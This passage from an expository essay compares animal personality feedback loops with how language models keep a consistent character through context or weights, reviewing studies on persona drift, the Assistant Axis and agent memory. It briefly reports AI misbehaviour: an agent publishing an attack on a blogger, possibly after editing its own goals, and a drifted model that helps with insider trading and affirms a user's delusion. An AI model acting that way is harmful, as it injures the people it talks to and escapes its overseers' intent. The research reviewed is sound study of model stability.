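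But the same feedback doubles the lasting differences in behaviour that come from p. The gizzard experiment is therefore strong evidence that feedback alone can't preserve an accidental difference between knots, but weaker evidence that feedback doesn't enlarge differences that already have another cause.

Whether the birds fed together or alone may also have mattered. The knots ate their experimental diets in groups but chose their food alone. Individuals differed consistently in gizzard mass after group feeding, but these differences disappeared when the birds fed alone. Mathot, Dekinga and Piersma suggest that competition or other interactions in a flock may influence how much each bird eats, and therefore its gizzard size. This would be a feedback loop through an extrinsic state, but they have yet to test it.

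### Cannibals and a model heron

A positive loop has better support in salamander larvae that eat one another. Sih and colleagues list 14 mechanisms that could link state and behaviour in a loop. Only two of them, the effect of insulin on overeating and this cannibalism, have predictions that come from empirical work rather than models or verbal arguments. Kishida and co-authors found in 2011 that the loop between size and cannibalism weakens when predators are present.

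Kishida and co-authors relied on existing differences in the larvae's size rather than altering it. Sih and colleagues consider this acceptable because natural variation can be enough to start the loop. However, large larvae may also differ from small ones in other ways, such as in their genes. The comparison with and without predators partly makes up for this by showing what happens when something interferes with the loop itself.

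Sih and colleagues propose a fuller experiment on the same animals. Researchers would feed some larvae more to make them larger, measure mouth size and cannibalism regularly until the larvae became adults, and add predatory dragonfly larvae to some tanks. The theory predicts that positive feedback will be most common when conditions are moderately favourable, and that negative feedback will predominate when they are very good or very bad.

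This loop is understandably easier to find than the one in knots. A knot's gizzard adjusts to a new diet in about a week, but a larva's mouth does not shrink when the larva misses a few meals. Differences in mouth size therefore hardly decay, so even weak positive feedback can make the animals diverge.

A recent stickleback study is closer to what people often picture as a feedback between boldness and feeding, but it tests less than its title suggests. For *State-behaviour feedbacks between boldness and food intake shape escape responses in fish* (2025), Planas-Sitjà and Ioannou caught 42 wild sticklebacks and tested fish on three days in a tank with a refuge, a patch of bloodworms and a mechanical heron. A tracking system triggered the heron's attack. The researchers measured boldness by how soon a fish first left the refuge, and this measure had a repeatability of 0.37.

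Among fish that had eaten the same number of worms, bolder fish were better at escaping the heron. Fish reacted and recovered more slowly the more they had eaten.

The researchers measured boldness but did not alter it, and each fish chose how much to eat. Some other difference, such as metabolic rate, could have made certain fish both bold and hungry. The study also did not show that a full stomach or a narrow escape changed a fish's boldness afterwards. The time the fish took to leave the refuge did not change detectably over the three days. The results support several of the links needed for a feedback loop, but they do not show that the full loop occurs.

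### Whether most feedback is negative

In their review, Laskowski and colleagues conclude that most experiments that alter state suggest negative feedback, which would fit the weak link between intrinsic states and personality. They add that negative feedback alone cannot explain why lasting differences exist.

The conclusion describes the experiments fairly, but it depends heavily on experiments about food. Researchers alter energy reserves more often than any other state, and this is also where theory most clearly predicts negative feedback. They have altered skill, reputation or social rank much less often, although the theoretical case for positive feedback is stronger there. The salamander results suggest that states that are hard to reverse also deserve more attention.

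It also depends on the assumption that taking risks leaves hungry animals better fed, which is the second half of the loop. The experiments in Moran and colleagues' meta-analysis show that poorly fed animals usually take more risks, but not that they get more food as a result. Where food is scarce or predators are quick, a hungry animal could take risks and stay hungry. Researchers did examine both halves in the red knots, and the feedback appeared to be positive but too weak to preserve the differences they had created.

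Personality can persist under negative feedback as long as something other than the feedback keeps the animals different. In the equation with lasting preferences, a decay of 0.10 and a feedback of −0.09 reduce the lasting differences in behaviour to about 53% of what they would be without feedback. An animal with bold genes still ends up bolder than its neighbours, though its fuller stomach makes it less bold than its genes alone would.

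## The case that a language model's consistency comes from its context

One view is that context keeps a language model's behaviour consistent, as internal state does for an animal. A chatbot would then stay blunt for a whole conversation because the text so far is blunt. Researchers can test this directly, because they can delete a message or copy an entire conversation without changing the model's weights. Changing an animal's state is much harder. A biologist has to feed it, starve it or wait for its gizzard to shrink, and other things about the animal may also change.

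The idea owes much to *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023), which describes a chatbot as playing a character. The paper mainly concerns base models, which have had no further training as assistants. If the text opens with a description of a helpful assistant and some sample dialogue, the model is likely to continue with something such an assistant would say. The conversation then adds to the description and may override it, so the character can become one the designers never intended.

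Shanahan and colleagues compare this to a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot has supposedly thought of an object. A person would choose an object and stick to it, but the model only produces answers that fit its earlier ones. If the player asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that fits just as well. (A model that writes hidden notes before answering could record an object there, but the notes would then be part of its context.) On this account, many different characters likewise fit the first few lines of a conversation, and each further line rules some out.

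### The loop between replies and context

Let C(t) be the context before reply number t, r(t) the reply, u(t) the user's answer to it and θ the weights. Then

r(t) ~ p_θ( · | C(t))

C(t + 1) = C(t) + r(t) + u(t)

In the first line, the software draws the reply at random, with probabilities set by the weights and the current context. Luo and Laban (2026) write this step almost the same way in *SPASM*. In the second line, the plus signs mean that the software adds the reply and the answer to the end of the text.

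These lines correspond to the two equations for animals. The context takes the place of the animal's state, and the weights determine how it affects behaviour. In the second line, the model's behaviour becomes part of its next state, which completes the feedback loop. The text does not diminish by itself as an animal's fat does.

Suppose a user writes that some code won't run, and the model happens to reply, "Post the error message." The user pastes it in without comment. The context now contains a brisk exchange, so another brisk reply is likely, perhaps "Missing bracket, line 12." If the model had happened to begin with "That's frustrating! Could you show me the error?", the user might have thanked it. The context would then have contained both the model's warm reply and the user's thanks, and each would have made a warm second reply more likely.

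A simple invented model illustrates how large an effect chance could have here. Suppose that a language model's weights influence the next reply as much as two past replies would, one warm and one curt. After N replies, of which W were warm, the probability that the next one is warm is (1 + W)/(2 + N). One warm reply raises it from 1/2 to 2/3, and a second raises it to 3/4. By the hundredth reply, a single reply shifts the probability by less than one percentage point, so early replies matter most, as early experience does in an animal's sensitive period.

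Under this rule, the long-run share of warm replies in a conversation is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, even though every conversation uses the same weights. If we treat each conversation as an individual, the repeatability of warmth is 1/3, close to the average of 0.37 for animal behaviour. If the weights count for as much as 20 past replies, repeatability falls to about 0.05, and about 95% of conversations settle between 29% and 71% warm replies. The same loop can therefore produce strong individuality or almost none, depending on how much the weights count. How strongly real models' replies reinforce later ones has to be measured.

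### Which parts of the context a model's behaviour can change

A model's replies affect some parts of its context and not others, so context can keep behaviour consistent with or without a loop.

| Part of the context | Can the model's behaviour change it? | How long it lasts | Closest equivalent in animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Normally not | Until the deployer changes it | A fixed state, such as adult body size |
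| The model's earlier replies | Yes, with every reply | One conversation | Recent experience |
| The user's messages | Indirectly | One conversation | Extrinsic state, such as a neighbour's aggression |
| Memory files the model writes | Yes | Across conversations | A skill that the animal has practised |

*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence that fixed instructions can give the same weights very different characters. The researchers ran agents on Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents. An agent is a language model that software runs repeatedly and connects to tools, so that it can act without waiting for a user. Five of the agents used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and differed only in a file describing their character. The software loaded this file at the start of each session, and the agents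 could not edit it.

Over a week of about 400 sessions each, an agent told to speak rarely but with certainty averaged 9 words per post or comment, while one given an explainer's character averaged 261. A contrarian agent used 33 phrases of disagreement per 100 sentences, compared with 11 for the agent with the default file. When Wilson and colleagues kept the default file and changed the model instead, the average length of a post or comment ranged only from 92 to 216 words.

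That comparison favours context partly because the researchers chose characters that were as different as possible. They also used only one agent per character. Each agent's earlier activity stayed in its context along with the file, so its own posts may have helped to maintain the differences that the file created.

Some designs include past behaviour in the fixed instructions. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) describes Ada, an agent whose identity comes entirely from text that software puts into its context. That text includes six of Ada's replies, copied word for word from real sessions, as examples of how to respond.

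Designers also disagree about whether an agent should be able to edit its own character. The system in *SemaClaw* (2026) keeps the character file fixed and separate from the agent's growing notes, because mixing the two can make behaviour shift unpredictably. The standard template from OpenClaw, the software that Wilson and colleagues used, instead invites the agent to update its character file as it learns who it is.

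Each exchange adds text to the conversation, and that text can change the positions a model states. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models the same questions before and after a task. They compared p(y | x) with p(y | x, c), where x is the question, y the answer and c the text that accumulated in between. After debating moral dilemmas and safety questions with another model, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9%. GPT-5 changed its position in 72.7% of cases when the other model tried to persuade it by supplying information.

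Reading had a smaller effect than argument. Grok 4 changed its position most often after reading political texts of up to 80,000 words, in 27.2% of cases. The models' actions changed too. When GPT-5 had to choose between actions that implied different positions, its choice changed in 40.6% of cases after a debate.

These figures may overstate the effect of context, since replies are partly random and some answers would change if researchers asked the same question twice. Claude also kept about three quarters of its positions, and the experiment does not show why. The reason may have been its weights, or its own earlier arguments, which were still in the context.

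A language model doesn't control the user's messages, but it influences them because the user responds to what it writes. This influence is easiest to study when the other speaker is also a language model. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. A model debating a copy of itself settled into a style typical of that model, which suggests that weights matter too. When two different models debated, each pulled the other towards its own style, but not equally. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, while GPT-4.1 nano changed easily. This feedback tends to make the two speakers more alike, as aggression between neighbours does.

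Even the labels in the history affect a model's consistency. When two models talk, one sometimes begins to mirror the other and loses its assigned character. Luo and Laban reduced this by labelling each line of the history as the model's own or its partner's, without changing the words or the model's weights.

### How identical agents grow apart

If context works like state, identical agents should become different once chance gives them different histories. Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2024) reported an early example in *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities*. They scattered ten agents across a 50-by-50 grid. All ten used the same Llama 2 model and started with no character description or memories.

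At each step, each agent sent a message to any others within five squares, wrote a summary of its situation, and then moved or stayed. The summary was its memory and went into its next prompt. The agents soon began to mention things that did not exist on the grid, including a hidden treasure. By step 100, one agent's memory described an alliance of all ten agents to find the treasure. A chance remark had become part of the agents' state and was still influencing what they wrote.

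The researchers gave each agent a 93-question version of the Myers-Briggs test at the start and again after 100 steps. The test sorts people into 16 personality types. At the start, nine of the ten agents had the same type, and the tenth differed by one letter. After 100 steps, there were five types, and the most common one included four agents.

The agents did diverge, but probably by less than their test results suggest. Their scores on three of the test's four scales began near the midpoint, so a few different answers could change an agent's type. Eight of the ten agents also moved from "feeling" to "thinking", so part of the change was common to most of them. The researchers tested the agents only twice, so they did not show that each agent would keep its new type, as an animal with a personality would.

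In further runs, agents that could exchange messages developed more types than agents that could not. Exchanging messages therefore seems to have made these agents differ more from one another, whereas living in a group had no detectable effect on individuality in the cloned mollies.

### Memory that an agent writes for itself

Stored memory extends the loop beyond a single conversation. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes six agents that ran on the open internet for about twelve weeks. Each time the software woke an agent, it loaded into the context the files where the agent had earlier described who it was and how it should act. The agent could rewrite these files and so change the starting point of its next session. Early in the project, one agent spent most of its daily budget waking up and going back to sleep. After the researchers made it wake less often, it named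 itself sami and rewrote its character file around a greeting to "the next self who wakes up".

Masumori and colleagues measured how easily they could tell the agents apart by the content of each agent's writing. In writing that was not a reply to anyone, the differences rose from near zero in early April to a peak in mid-May, then stayed well above their starting level. In conversation, the agents remained hard to tell apart.

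The growth of these differences fits a positive feedback loop. Fixed weights alone would explain why the agents differed, but not easily why the differences grew. However, the agents ran on four different models, and the researchers changed the agents' instructions and software during the study. Two pairs of agents shared a model, so comparing the agents within each pair would be a cleaner test.

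Agents that can revise their characters may rarely do so. In *MicroVerse*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) put 25 agents, all using Claude Haiku 4.5, in a simulated world where water was scarce. Each agent's profile listed its values and moral limits. Once an agent had recorded enough important memories, the software showed it the profile and let it make changes. In runs of 40 steps, five agents revised their profiles when the threshold for memories was low, and only one did when it was high.

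In longer runs, the agents added 111 moral limits, including 27 against deceiving themselves. Both helpful and ruthless characters added such limits, which suggests that the model's training or the wording of the prompt influenced the revisions. If so, letting agents rewrite their characters could make them more alike, as negative feedback would. Ng and colleagues caution that a revised profile does not show that an agent's actions have changed.

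It can be hard to tell afterwards whether an agent changed itself. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun published an article attacking a blogger. The blogger offers two explanations in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Someone may have told the agent to fight back, or the agent may have become hostile by repeatedly editing its own goals. The blogger does not settle which is right.

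### Clearing and copying the context

If a model's individuality comes from its context, clearing the context should remove that individuality, and copying the context should transfer it. The first prediction is true almost by definition for copies of one model, because they share their weights and only chance can make them differ when their contexts are also the same. In terms of repeatability, the weights contribute nothing to the variance among copies. A good deal of character may remain after the context is cleared, but it will be the same in every copy.

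In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) investigated an agent named Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, that had begun to refer to Paul as someone else after losing part of its context. Because of a fault, the software included Paul's character description only when the session began, though it kept the conversation history on later turns.

Fraile Navarro reproduced the fault in 37 of 40 sessions that each included at least one automated check-in. The agent treated Paul as someone else, for example, or failed to recognise that the user was talking to it. When the description was present on every turn, none of 20 sessions went wrong. But conversation history could also sustain the character for a while without the description. When a rich conversation with a person replaced the check-ins, the agent did not treat Paul as someone else in any of 20 sessions.

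The Paul persona did not always persist as well as it seemed to. Among the 18 agents that had gone wrong and then apparently recovered, only one still identified as Paul when asked who was speaking, and the rest called themselves Claude. All 17 agents that had the description throughout identified as Paul. When Fraile Navarro restored the description at the time of the test, the agent identified as Paul again in all ten sessions where this was tried. The name Claude could come from training, but the system prompt still contained more than 27,000 characters of the software's own instructions, so the agents may have taken their identity from another part of the context.

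Restoring an agent's original instructions may not fully restore its original behaviour once it has built up memories. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, replaced an agent's cautious description of itself with a decisive one, let it accumulate memories and then put the cautious description back. The agent's score for decisiveness rose from 2.0 to 7.0 and then fell only to 5.4, so about two thirds of the change remained. This resembles an animal staying in a new state after the cause has gone.

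However, the test used only five tasks, and the agent's memories came from users who preferred quick, confident answers. An agent given the cautious description throughout might have become nearly as decisive after meeting the same users, but Tallam did not include that comparison.

The evidence on copying is stronger. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) simulated a society of fifty agents, all running on one model. Each agent had a fixed character description and wrote its own memory. In a separate run, they added an agent with a strongly authoritarian character.

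When ordinary agents received the authoritarian agent's memory but kept their own descriptions, their results on personality tests moved about 60% of the way towards the authoritarian agent's. When they received its description but kept their own memories, their results moved almost as far. The two effects add up to more than 100%, presumably because a memory reflects the character of the agent that wrote it.

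The effect also appeared outside tests. When Alisch and colleagues exchanged two agents' memories and conversation histories and restarted the simulation, each agent behaved like the other from its next turn. This is about the closest possible equivalent of transplanting one animal's state into another. The main weakness is that all twenty pairs in the personality tests used the same authoritarian donor, whose extreme character may have been unusually easy to pass on.

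Copying is less reliable when the weights differ. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave three models the same character description and the same memories of refusing to cut corners, then tested in 5,760 runs whether the models would follow rules under pressure. All three promised to comply, but their behaviour differed significantly between only some pairs of models. Adding the description and memories made one model much more compliant and had almost no effect on the other two. The same context can lead to different behaviour in different models, much as a larger body makes a jumping spider better at escaping predators and a blackcap worse.

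## The case that a language model's consistency comes from its weights

A chatbot has a recognisable manner in its first reply, even when its context contains only the user's question. Most of that manner must come from the weights, because the model has no instructions to follow and no earlier replies to match. The same manner appears in every new conversation, although only the weights carry over from the last one. Supporters of this view can argue that training builds a default character, and that context moves a model away from it only temporarily. Much of that character is formed in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

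The agent Paul is a small example, because it often reverted to the name Claude after losing its character description. In one version of the experiment, Fraile Navarro removed Paul's name from the user's message. None of ten agents treated Paul as someone else, and they seemed to be chatting normally, but all ten called themselves Claude when asked who was speaking. The default identity had replaced Paul, perhaps partly because of the software's own instructions, even though the conversation history still supported the character.

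### Assigned styles that wear off

If a language model's default character is in its weights, a model instructed to act differently should eventually return to that character. Reani, Zhang and Tian tested this in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) with 100 scripts of 100 user messages each, about entertainment, finance, medicine or mental health. Three models answered every script three times: once with no added instructions, once instructed to be sarcastic, and once instructed to be cold and machine-like. Another language model, which the researchers had calibrated against human raters, scored all 90,000 replies from 1 to 7 on qualities such as inappropriateness and warmth.

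The researchers then measured how far each reply was from the same model's default reply to the same message. A distance of 0 would mean the instructions had no effect.

| Model | Sarcastic style, early | Sarcastic style, late | Cold style, early | Cold style, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.78 | 1.16 | 2.71 | 1.96 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.84 | 1.12 | 2.61 | 2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.80 | 3.65 | 2.97 | 2.51 |

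DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini lost more than half of their sarcasm, and all three models lost some of their coldness. Feedback from the models' own replies does not easily explain this, because a history full of sarcastic replies should have led to more sarcasm. Ko and Geiping discuss the similar idea that models talking without a human partner converge on whatever manner their training reinforced most.

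But context could also have helped restore the default. The user's messages were fixed in advance, so the imaginary user never took offence or replied in kind, and a polite user may draw polite replies. The software also dropped older text from long conversations. If it dropped the style instructions too, the default returned because the instructions were gone. Sarcasm faded about twice as much in conversations about finance, medicine and mental health as in those about entertainment.

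The difference between models is stronger evidence that consistency comes from the weights. Gemini had the same instructions and user messages as the other models but stayed almost as sarcastic as it began. A cleaner test would keep the instructions in the context throughout and have the user respond naturally to the assigned style. If the model still returned to its default style, the weights would be the most likely reason.

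### How researchers found the Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the default character inside the models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each layer of a model represents every token it processes as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If the activations differ consistently between when a model plays a pirate and when it plays a judge, a direction in that space leads from one character to the other.

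The team gave each model 275 roles, from gamer to oracle. They wrote five system prompts for each role and asked the same 240 questions under each prompt, which produced 1,200 replies per role. Another language model checked whether each reply played the role. The team then averaged the activations over the replies that passed to find the role's position. They found the default character's position in the same way, using 1,200 replies that the model gave with either instructions to behave normally or no system prompt.

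Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a set of points is most spread out. In all three models, the main direction it found ran from fantastical characters, such as a bard or a ghost, to roles such as reviewer and consultant. The default character was at the consultant's end, only 3% of the way in from the edge of the range. On each of the next nine directions, it was much closer to the middle. These models' characters therefore seem to differ mainly in how much they resemble the default assistant.

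The team defined the Assistant Axis as

v = (average activations of the default assistant) − (average activations across fully played roles)

A reply's position on the axis is how far its activations point along v. Traits like transparent and grounded are towards the Assistant end, and enigmatic and dramatic are towards the other.

To test whether the axis affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues added or subtracted multiples of v while the models were writing. Qwen normally gave its name as Qwen even when its system prompt told it to be a debugger. When the team pushed it away from the Assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, theatrical prose when pushed far enough in that direction. Pushing the models towards the Assistant end made them less likely to give harmful replies when a prompt assigned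 them a villainous role.

The default's position on the map supports the view that consistency comes from the weights, since a model takes up that position without any instructions, and models from three companies all have it at the same end. But the map also shows that context has a strong effect, since every other position came from giving the same weights a different system prompt.

Post-training may also explain less of a model's default character than the simplest version of the argument implies. The team examined a version of Gemma that had not yet been post-trained and found almost the same main direction. When they pushed models at this stage towards the Assistant end, the models more often completed "My job is to" with a supportive or professional role, such as therapist or consultant, and less often with a religious one. Training on text prediction had apparently already produced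 a range of characters, including helpful humans, and post-training then moved the default to one end. The default is still in the weights, but much of its content seems to come from text that people wrote.

### When models leave the default

Lu and colleagues tested whether the models stayed near the Assistant end by running 100 conversations in each of four areas: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI. Each conversation lasted up to 15 turns. Another language model played the user, and the model under test had no system prompt. The team repeated the experiment with three different models as the user.

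The tested models mostly stayed within the normal Assistant range during coding and writing, but moved well away from it in the therapy-like and philosophical conversations. Researchers call such a gradual departure from an assigned or default character "persona drift". All three models drifted, whichever model played the user, although the details varied. For example, Gemma also drifted somewhat when users wanted creative writing in a particular voice.

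In the coding and writing conversations, the models kept to their default without instructions, which favours the weights as the source of their consistency. However, users in those conversations kept asking for the sort of help that assistants usually give, so the steady context may have kept the models consistent. The drift in the other conversations clearly favours context, since the weights were the same throughout.

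The team also found that the user's latest message predicted between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. Replies were Assistant-like after requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits, and further from the Assistant end after emotional disclosures and demands that the model describe its inner experience.

The user's latest message predicted only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. If each message moved the model a little further from its current position, the message should have predicted more of that variation. The models instead seem to have responded mainly to what the user had just written, without building up much momentum of their own. In the terms used for animals, they were responding to a labile extrinsic state. A feedback loop could still run through the user, whose messages depended on the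 model's earlier replies.

In one conversation, Qwen returned to the default set by its weights without being told to. The user began by telling it to act as an information broker who helped with insider trading, and its position on the axis dropped sharply. The user then asked for ordinary explanations, including how a hobby trader might do research, and these requests gradually brought Qwen back into the Assistant range. Qwen had complied with the earlier unethical requests every time, but when the user next asked for something harmful, a fake passport, it refused in half of the team's repeated runs.

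Models may be less consistent over longer coding sessions. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models in long sessions in which agents wrote software, and found substantial drift in some of them, mainly in their tone and how they described themselves. Some models drifted almost immediately, others only after tens of steps, and one hardly changed. Models from the same developer did not reliably drift by similar amounts. The 15-turn conversations may therefore have been too short to reveal drift in coding, or the three models may have been unusually stable.

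### Limiting movement along the axis

Lu and colleagues also tried to stop the drift directly. At selected layers, they replaced the activations h with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the position on the axis, with v scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the model is at 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v, which brings the model to 5. If the model is at 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. The team set τ at about the assistant's typical position. They applied the limit to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

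This limit reduced harmful replies to prompts that assigned a harmful role by nearly 60%, without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. The team also replayed several troubling conversations with the same user messages. In one, a user who believed they were uncovering a theory of AI consciousness mentioned that their family was worried. Without the limit, Qwen told the user, "You're not losing touch with reality." With it, Qwen replied more cautiously and did not encourage the delusion.

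The limit changed neither the weights nor the user's messages, so its success suggests that context affects behaviour partly by moving the model along this axis. Without the limit, the models did not stay near their default, which counts against the strongest claims that consistency comes from the weights. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training only loosely tethers models to the Assistant character. They tested only three openly available models, and none was a frontier model or used a separate reasoning stage, so newer models could be more firmly tethered.

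### Training a character or prompting it

Developers can also change a model's character by fine-tuning, which means training it further on chosen examples. Lu and colleagues' method builds on *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper by Chen and co-authors that found directions for single traits, such as the tendency to flatter users. According to Lu and colleagues, the paper also showed that fine-tuning can push a model along these directions, often in unexpected ways, and that researchers can detect the change in the model's activations. A prompt can change character too, but the effects of fine-tuning remain when the context is empty.

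Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, used a prompted model's answers to train characters into other models. They described each of 11 characters, including a humorous one and a malicious one, in about ten first-person statements. With a character's statements in its system prompt, a larger model answered questions in character. The team then trained three small models to prefer those answers to their own ordinary ones, without showing them the statements. Finally, they trained each small model on text it had written about itself and on conversations between two copies of itself.

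The trained characters were harder to break than characters produced by system prompts or by adding directions to the activations. Training also made different models more alike. In one test, each model repeatedly chose between two traits drawn from a list of about 150, and the traits were ranked by how often it chose them. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after they were trained on the same characters.

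These results are good evidence that weights can hold a detailed character and make it harder to dislodge. They also show that developers can create much the same character through either training or a prompt, since the training examples came from a model that was following a prompt.

The advantage of fine-tuning is less clear in long conversations. In *Point of Order*, Merrill and Srivastava (2025) simulated public meetings using models that imitated real judges, school board members and councillors. Some models had only a system prompt with a description of the official and examples of their speech. Others had a system prompt and were also fine-tuned on transcripts of real meetings. A program trained on the officials' real speech then guessed who was speaking in each simulated turn.

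The researchers compared the program's accuracy in the first and last tenths of each meeting. Accuracy changed by an average of 0.128 for prompted characters and 0.080 for fine-tuned ones, and fine-tuned characters changed less in 12 of 18 comparisons. If the two methods were equally good and the comparisons independent, fine-tuned characters would still change less in at least 12 comparisons about 12% of the time, so this is only modest evidence that fine-tuning makes characters more consistent. Results were mixed on a separate measure of whether each turn was plausible for its speaker, and fine-tuned versions of one model changed more than the prompted ones.

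The fine-tuned characters changed partly for the better, becoming more recognisable in later turns. Merrill and Srivastava suggest this happened because the training examples usually included earlier dialogue. A simulated meeting starts with almost none, so its context comes to resemble the training examples only as the conversation goes on. The character was in the weights, but the models expressed it fully only in a suitable context.

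### Weights as a rule for responding to context

That last result supports a reply from those who attribute consistency to context. Weights may fix only how a model responds to context, much as an animal's genotype fixes how it responds to its state. On this view, a model's default character is its response to an empty context.

Every reply depends on both the weights and the context, so it makes no sense to ask which contributed more to a single reply. The question makes sense only for differences between replies, and the answer depends on which replies a researcher compares. Context and chance explain all the differences between copies of one model, while weights and chance explain all the differences between different models given the same context.

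Merrill and Srivastava's data allow a comparison that varies both. They changed the system prompts and measured how often a program accepted a simulated turn as the official's own speech.

| System prompt | Without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning | Gain from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 34% | 25 points |
| Full | 32% | 64% | 32 points |
| Full, minus statistics about the official's speech | 32% | 89% | 57 points |

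A fine-tuned model with no system prompt did about as well as an ordinary model with a full one, which suggests that weights can replace much of what the prompt provides. But the gain from fine-tuning more than doubled between the first row and the last. If the effects of weights and context simply added together, the gain would be the same in every row. So the weights changed how the models responded to their instructions, as we would expect if the reply from the context side is right.

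The reply still does not settle the disagreement, because some rules respond to context much more than others. The equation for animals with lasting preferences helps to show why:

b(t) = h · s(t) + p

Let s now stand for the context, with 0 for an empty one. The weights fix both p, the model's behaviour in an empty context, and h, how much context changes that behaviour. Suppose s has a standard deviation of 1 across the contexts a model is given. If h is 0.1, the model's behaviour has a standard deviation of only 0.1 around its default, so the model will seem to have much the same character everywhere. If h is 2, the standard deviation is 2, and the model will behave consistently only across similar contexts.

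Both models follow a rule for responding to context, but saying that context explains the first one's consistency would be misleading. Similarly, an animal's genotype is a rule for responding to state, but if the animal is bold whether it is hungry or full, its state does little to explain why it is consistently bold.

The comparison with genotypes therefore removes the need to choose between weights and context, but it leaves open how strongly context affects each kind of behaviour. Lu and colleagues' results suggest a weak effect during short coding conversations and a strong one when users discuss their distress or the model's possible consciousness. A researcher could estimate p for a chatbot's bluntness by asking it for criticism in a new conversation with no instructions. Asking for the same criticism after twenty blunt replies, and in a separate conversation after twenty gentle ones,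 would show how much the context adds.

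## Whether a model's own replies reinforce its later behaviour

After twenty blunt replies, a chatbot may stay blunt because it continues the pattern of the replies in its context. It may also stay blunt because the user has become blunt or because the system prompt contains an instruction to be blunt. Only the first of these causes would be direct feedback from the model's own replies to its later behaviour, similar to the way practice can maintain an animal's skill.

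People who attribute a model's consistency to its context would expect its replies to reinforce its later behaviour, since a program that continues text should also continue its own manner. Those who attribute it to the weights would expect this feedback to be weak, or negative, so that the model returns to its default character after a departure. Most research on persona drift can't settle the question because it measures how much a model's behaviour has changed but not what caused the change.

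### Three sources of drift

A model can leave its assigned character because the system prompt loses influence as the conversation gets longer, because the user's messages lead it to respond in a different manner, or because its own earlier replies act as examples for the next one. To tell these causes apart, a researcher has to change one part of the context and keep the rest the same.

| Source of drift | What to change | What to keep the same | Is there a loop? |
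|---|---|---|---|
| Fading system prompt | How recently the prompt appeared | Both speakers' messages | No |
| The user | The user's messages | The prompt and the model's replies | Only if the user reacts to the model |
| The model's own replies | The earlier replies | The prompt and the user's messages | Yes |

Suppose a researcher copies a conversation, replaces the model's last blunt reply in one copy with a gentle one, and sends the same user messages to both copies. If the model's own replies have no influence, both copies will be equally blunt on average from the next reply onwards. If the feedback is positive, the edited copy will be gentler for a while, and the difference may grow. If the feedback is negative, the edited copy will be blunter. This test is simpler than the one for animals, because an animal's fat and skills take time to fade even without feedback.

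The average amount of drift does not show whether the feedback is positive or negative. A model could leave its assigned character in each of a hundred conversations while its behaviour across them became either more varied or more alike.

### Instructions that lose their influence

Much of the research on drift builds on an experiment in which two chatbots talked to each other. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B different system prompts, such as to always reply in French or to respond with lots of joy, and had them talk for eight rounds. For each round, they also replaced the partner's latest message with a test question, and a short program scored how well the answer followed the system prompt, from 0 to 1.

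Over 200 conversations, the chatbots gradually stopped following their own prompts. They also began to follow their partner's prompt, which they could only pick up from what the partner wrote. The two chatbots were converging by the criteria used for animals.

Li and colleagues suggested that the system prompt was receiving less of the model's attention. To compute the next token, a model gives each earlier token a weight, called attention, and these weights add up to 1. If attention were spread evenly, a 100-token prompt would get 10% of it in a 1,000-token context and 5% in a 2,000-token context, whether the user or the model had written the rest.

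The researchers tracked the prompt's share in one part of a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B, during 12 conversations. The share hardly changed while the model wrote a reply, but dropped sharply between replies, after the partner's new message arrived. The partner's text therefore seems to have displaced the prompt more than the model's own text did.

This shows only that attention and obedience declined together. Li and colleagues then raised the prompt's share of attention by replacing a share π with π^k, where k is between 0 and 1. If k is 0.5, a share of 10% becomes 32%. The chatbots followed their prompts better but did slightly worse on a test of general knowledge. Repeating the system prompt also helped, more so in later rounds. Declining attention to the prompt is therefore a plausible cause of drift, but the drifting replies also stayed in the history, so the experiment does not rule out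 that the model's own replies reinforced the drift.

Part of the partner's influence may come from confusion about who wrote what. When Luo and Laban relabelled the history from each speaker's point of view, drift fell in all three models, and human checkers found no remaining mirroring. The largest improvement was in how consistently GPT-4o-mini described its character's emotions (0.75 standard deviations).

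### How long a reminder lasts

If drift happens because the prompt's influence fades, reminders should reduce it. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 1,200 conversations with four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model played a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) telling a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 turns, half of them by the student. After every four turns, four language models rated 18 symptoms from the latest exchange, for a total score between 0 and 54.

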